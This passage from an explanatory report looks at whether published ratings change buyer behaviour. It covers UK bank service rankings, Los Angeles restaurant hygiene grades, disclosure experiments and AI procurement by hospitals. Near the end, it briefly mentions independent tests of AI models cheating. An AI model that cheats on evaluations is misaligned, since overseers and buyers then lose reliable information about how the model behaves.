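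The average could also hide the first benefit a ranking is supposed to have, moving customers to better banks, because it counts each bank equally. Suppose one bank scores 60%, another scores 85%, and each has 100 customers. If 20 customers move from the worse bank to the better one and are as satisfied as its other customers, overall satisfaction rises from 72.5% to 75%, but the average of the two banks' scores stays at 72.5%.

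Customers have moved towards the top-ranked banks. Monzo's share of people who switched through the official switching service rose from 1.4% in 2018 to over 7% in 2025, while Lloyds Banking Group's fell from about 30% in 2015 to just under 11%. Lloyds puts the growth of the app-based banks down to features such as fee-free spending abroad and quick account opening. It's hard to separate the effect of these features from the effect of the rankings, since whatever attracts customers to a bank probably also makes them recommend it.

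More recent figures from a different survey are better. In 2026 banks and building societies overtook retailers for the first time in the UK Customer Satisfaction Index, scoring 82.0 out of 100 (LBC's *Banks and building societies leapfrog retailers in customer satisfaction index*). The Institute of Customer Service, which publishes the index, credits investment in training and technology, competition, and the Consumer Duty, a 2023 rule that requires financial firms to aim for good outcomes for customers. It doesn't mention the rankings. No comparable group of British banks was exempt from the order, so nobody can say what would have happened without it.

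#### The attempt to end the rankings

In January 2026 the CMA began a review of 33 old remedies, including the banking order, to see which it could remove. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and the industry body UK Finance asked it to abolish the rankings. Monzo asked it to keep them, and Tide, which serves small businesses, suggested publishing them less often. These positions are roughly what one would expect from the rankings, since Monzo repeatedly ranks first and HSBC came last for business accounts in 2023.

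The banks that wanted to abolish the rankings argued mainly that few people use them. Barclays cited an FCA survey from 2024 about where people look when they shop around for an everyday account:

| Source of information | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Price comparison websites | 50% |
| Individual banks' websites | 50% |
| Best-buy tables | 35% |
| The compulsory service rankings | 13% |

The CMA also asked 11 banks how many people visited the web pages that show the results. Most reported only hundreds of visits a month, according to the CMA's *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026), and Barclays says its figure includes staff checking the page. Only banks with branches have to pay to print, deliver and inspect posters.

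These figures probably understate the rankings' reach, because comparison websites can get the survey data directly, and some of their users may have seen the scores without knowing where they came from. 13% is also about one new customer in eight, which could be enough to make a bank care about its ranking. Monzo argues similarly in its *Response to CMA strategic review of markets remedies consultation* that public comparison gives banks a reason to improve even beyond the customers who switch.

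Barclays also pointed out that Trustpilot, a review website, has thousands of reviews of each bank, compared with 1,000 survey answers. But a smaller sample of ordinary customers is usually a better guide. People choose to write reviews, often because something went very well or very badly, while the survey company approaches customers who had not planned to say anything.

In August the CMA provisionally decided to remove the ranking duty because few people used the information and banks' customers could find equivalent information elsewhere, including in other figures that the FCA makes banks publish. News Anyway's *CMA removes 23 of 33 market remedies under review and keeps six* (2026) reports that the CMA's final decision on November 4 covered 31 of the 33 remedies but not the banking order, which it held back "given the range of views received". On November 16 the CMA published a supplementary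 provisional decision on the order and asked for views, according to its case timetable (2026). It has not announced a final decision on the order. The rankings continue, and Open Banking's *Banking Satisfaction Survey* (2026) lists new results from August 17.

Unlike banks, AI developers don't have to show customers their ratings, so a hospital learns about the AI Safety Index only if somebody there reads the news or looks for it. If about six years of compulsory display produced a figure of 13% for banks, the share of AI buyers who consult a safety rating may well be lower, although organisations spend more time on a large purchase than people do choosing a bank account.

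### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant customers see a hygiene grade when they are choosing where to eat, whereas bank customers rarely see a rating when they are choosing a bank. In January 1998, after a hidden-camera television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants letter-grade cards to display in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

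Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003. They used three kinds of data, which answer different questions:

- Inspection scores went up after the cards appeared.
- Restaurants' revenue, taken from tax records, started to depend on hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% for restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% for those with a C.
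- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

The hospital figures mattered most. Inspectors know that a lower letter will hurt a restaurant's business and may round a score of 89 up to 90, so higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. Hospitals don't see the grades, so their figures avoid this problem. Jin and Leslie concluded that customers had moved to cleaner restaurants and that restaurants had also improved their hygiene.

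In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the original study's hospital data, which covered 1995 to 1999, and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. Their analysis did not support the 20% reduction.

Their explanation is a salmonella outbreak, the largest in California's history, which hit the south of the state before the grades began. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions a year and the outbreak raises them to 125. When it ends, admissions return to 100, a fall of 20%, even if the cards have no effect. The north of the state, which the outbreak largely missed, shows no such fall, so a comparison of the two regions makes the fall look like an effect of the cards.

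Ho and colleagues checked this by analyzing other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades at the same time. None of them had, but they showed the same apparent effect as Los Angeles. This is strong evidence against the original hospital result, because grade cards posted in Los Angeles can't have reduced illness in those counties.

The reanalysis doesn't challenge the revenue result, so it's still reasonable to believe that customers reacted to the letters. But the claim that their reaction made people healthier has lost its support. An AI rating could similarly move contracts towards higher grades without changing the number of accidents. To find out, someone would have to count accidents independently of the grades and compare them with those in a group of developers exposed to the same general trends.

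### Whether people notice missing information

Jin also studied what buyers conclude when a seller says nothing. Under the unravelling argument, they assume the worst, so every seller except the worst has a reason to speak. Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021).

In the game, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and must either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should report it, and a receiver who gets a blank report should guess 1.

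Senders reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. This benefited them because receivers who got a blank report guessed too high on average. Suppose all senders with a 1 and half of those with a 2 stay silent. The average number among silent senders is then 1.33. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

Receivers did better when the researchers told them the true number after each round. They became more suspicious of blank reports, and senders disclosed more. Buyers of AI rarely get this feedback. For example, a hospital whose supplier did not disclose a failed safety test will probably never find out what the test showed.

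Students playing for small sums may be more careless than a purchasing department, but people also miss such signals when they spend their own money. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics before its release, usually because they expect bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 856 films and found that withheld films earned 10 to 30% more at the box office than similar films that critics had seen. Viewers were also more disappointed by the withheld films, which suggests that some had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

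A company that has to disclose something can still make it hard to read. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to report truthfully but could do so as a long sum that the receiver had to add up in limited time. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes. Some system cards run to hundreds of pages. Their length may reflect thoroughness, but a buyer who has only an afternoon to read one is in much the same position as the receivers.

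If a buyer sends every supplier the same written questions and puts the answers side by side, a missing answer is easier to notice than it would be in a long report.

### What AI buyers ask about

Companies that choose AI models do say that they care about safety. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies in 2024. Those who had switched models gave these reasons, and could name more than one:

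| Reason for switching models | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| New abilities | 41% |

The survey doesn't separate safety from security, so a company worried about leaking its own data would give the same answer as one worried about a model's dangerous abilities. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety. The four figures are so close together that their order hardly matters.

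In a smaller Menlo survey in 2025, only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A safety rating can't influence many purchases if most buyers never reconsider their supplier. They may have had good reasons to stay, since changing models means testing every application again.

Hospitals often get AI models through their software suppliers rather than choosing them directly. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate, and 79% of those got them from the supplier of their patient record software. Among hospitals with such models, 61% had checked their accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. Most of these models were not language models.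 But if record suppliers also choose the language model that writes the summaries, it is the supplier that needs to read the safety rating, and the hospital can only choose between suppliers.

In December 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain the developer's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The instructions were mainly about political neutrality. They require documents that developers write about their own products, and they don't tell agencies to consult any outside rating.

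No purchasing rule for AI in any country seems to give weight to a published safety rating of developers. Italy's procurement code gave weight to the country's legality rating of companies, and Italian companies with three stars won more contracts. Without such a rule for AI, a public official who pays more for a better-rated developer may have trouble defending the decision to an auditor.

There is some evidence that labels influence consumers. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Participants said they would be more willing to use an AI system if a label certified it as trustworthy, especially where a mistake would be serious, as in a medical diagnosis. But they didn't spend any money, and because the label could only be positive, the study can't show how people would react to a middling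 grade such as a C+.

No published experiment appears to have given buyers the grades of real AI developers and measured whether they paid more or changed supplier. A researcher could easily run one by asking purchasing staff to choose between two offers and showing the grades to a random half of them. If seeing the grades raised the share who picked the better-graded developer from 50% to 60%, about 390 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

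### A hospital choosing between a C+ and a C

Suppose a hospital is choosing between a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI to summarise patient notes. The July 2026 AI Safety Index gives Anthropic a C+ (2.66) and OpenAI a C (2.28). How much more should the hospital pay for the model from the company with the C+?

That depends on how often the developer with the higher grade is the more careful one. Suppose one of the two is careful and the other is not, and the hospital can't tell which. It expects failures to cost $50,000 a year with the careful developer and $100,000 with the other. If the higher-graded developer is the careful one with probability p, choosing it saves an expected (2p − 1) × $50,000 a year compared with choosing the lower-graded one.

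| How often the higher grade is right | Most the hospital should pay extra per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing |
| 60% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $30,000 |

A figure near the top of the table seems right for a gap this small. Independent tests of cheating give conflicting results on which of the two companies does better, and the grades depend partly on things like plans for controlling superhuman AI. The same hospital could reasonably use 80% or more when comparing either company with xAI, which got an F and also did badly in tests of its models.

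The grades also leave most of the hospital's practical questions open:

| What the hospital needs to know | What the C+ and the C tell it | Where it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model leave out allergies or invent diagnoses? | Nothing, since the index's benchmarks don't cover clinical summaries | A trial on the hospital's own past notes |
| Which version will it get, and who can change it? | Nothing, since each grade covers a whole company and its models can differ widely | The contract |
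| Does the finished product keep the safeguards that outsiders tested? | Nothing about products that other companies build on the model | The software supplier |
| Who can read and keep patients' data? | Very little, since privacy is one of many indicators | The contract and the hospital's data protection staff |
| How soon will the hospital hear about a failure? | Something about openness towards the public, but not towards customers | The contract |
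| Has the developer changed since the evidence closed on June 3, 2026? | Nothing | Newer system cards and outside tests |

A buyer could settle some of this with a trial in which doctors compare both models' summaries of the same 300 old notes without knowing which model wrote which. If a model makes no serious mistake in 300 notes, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake at least 95% of the time. But for a hospital that summarises 50,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would still mean 500 serious mistakes. A trial of this size can therefore rule out a bad model, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to use without a doctor checking the summaries.

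The trial also applies only to the version the hospital tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the doctors' results may no longer hold, whatever the developer's grade. The hospital should ask for notice of any change, time to repeat the trial, and the right to leave without a penalty if the new version does worse. Without that last right, the hospital could not act on the trial or on next year's grades.
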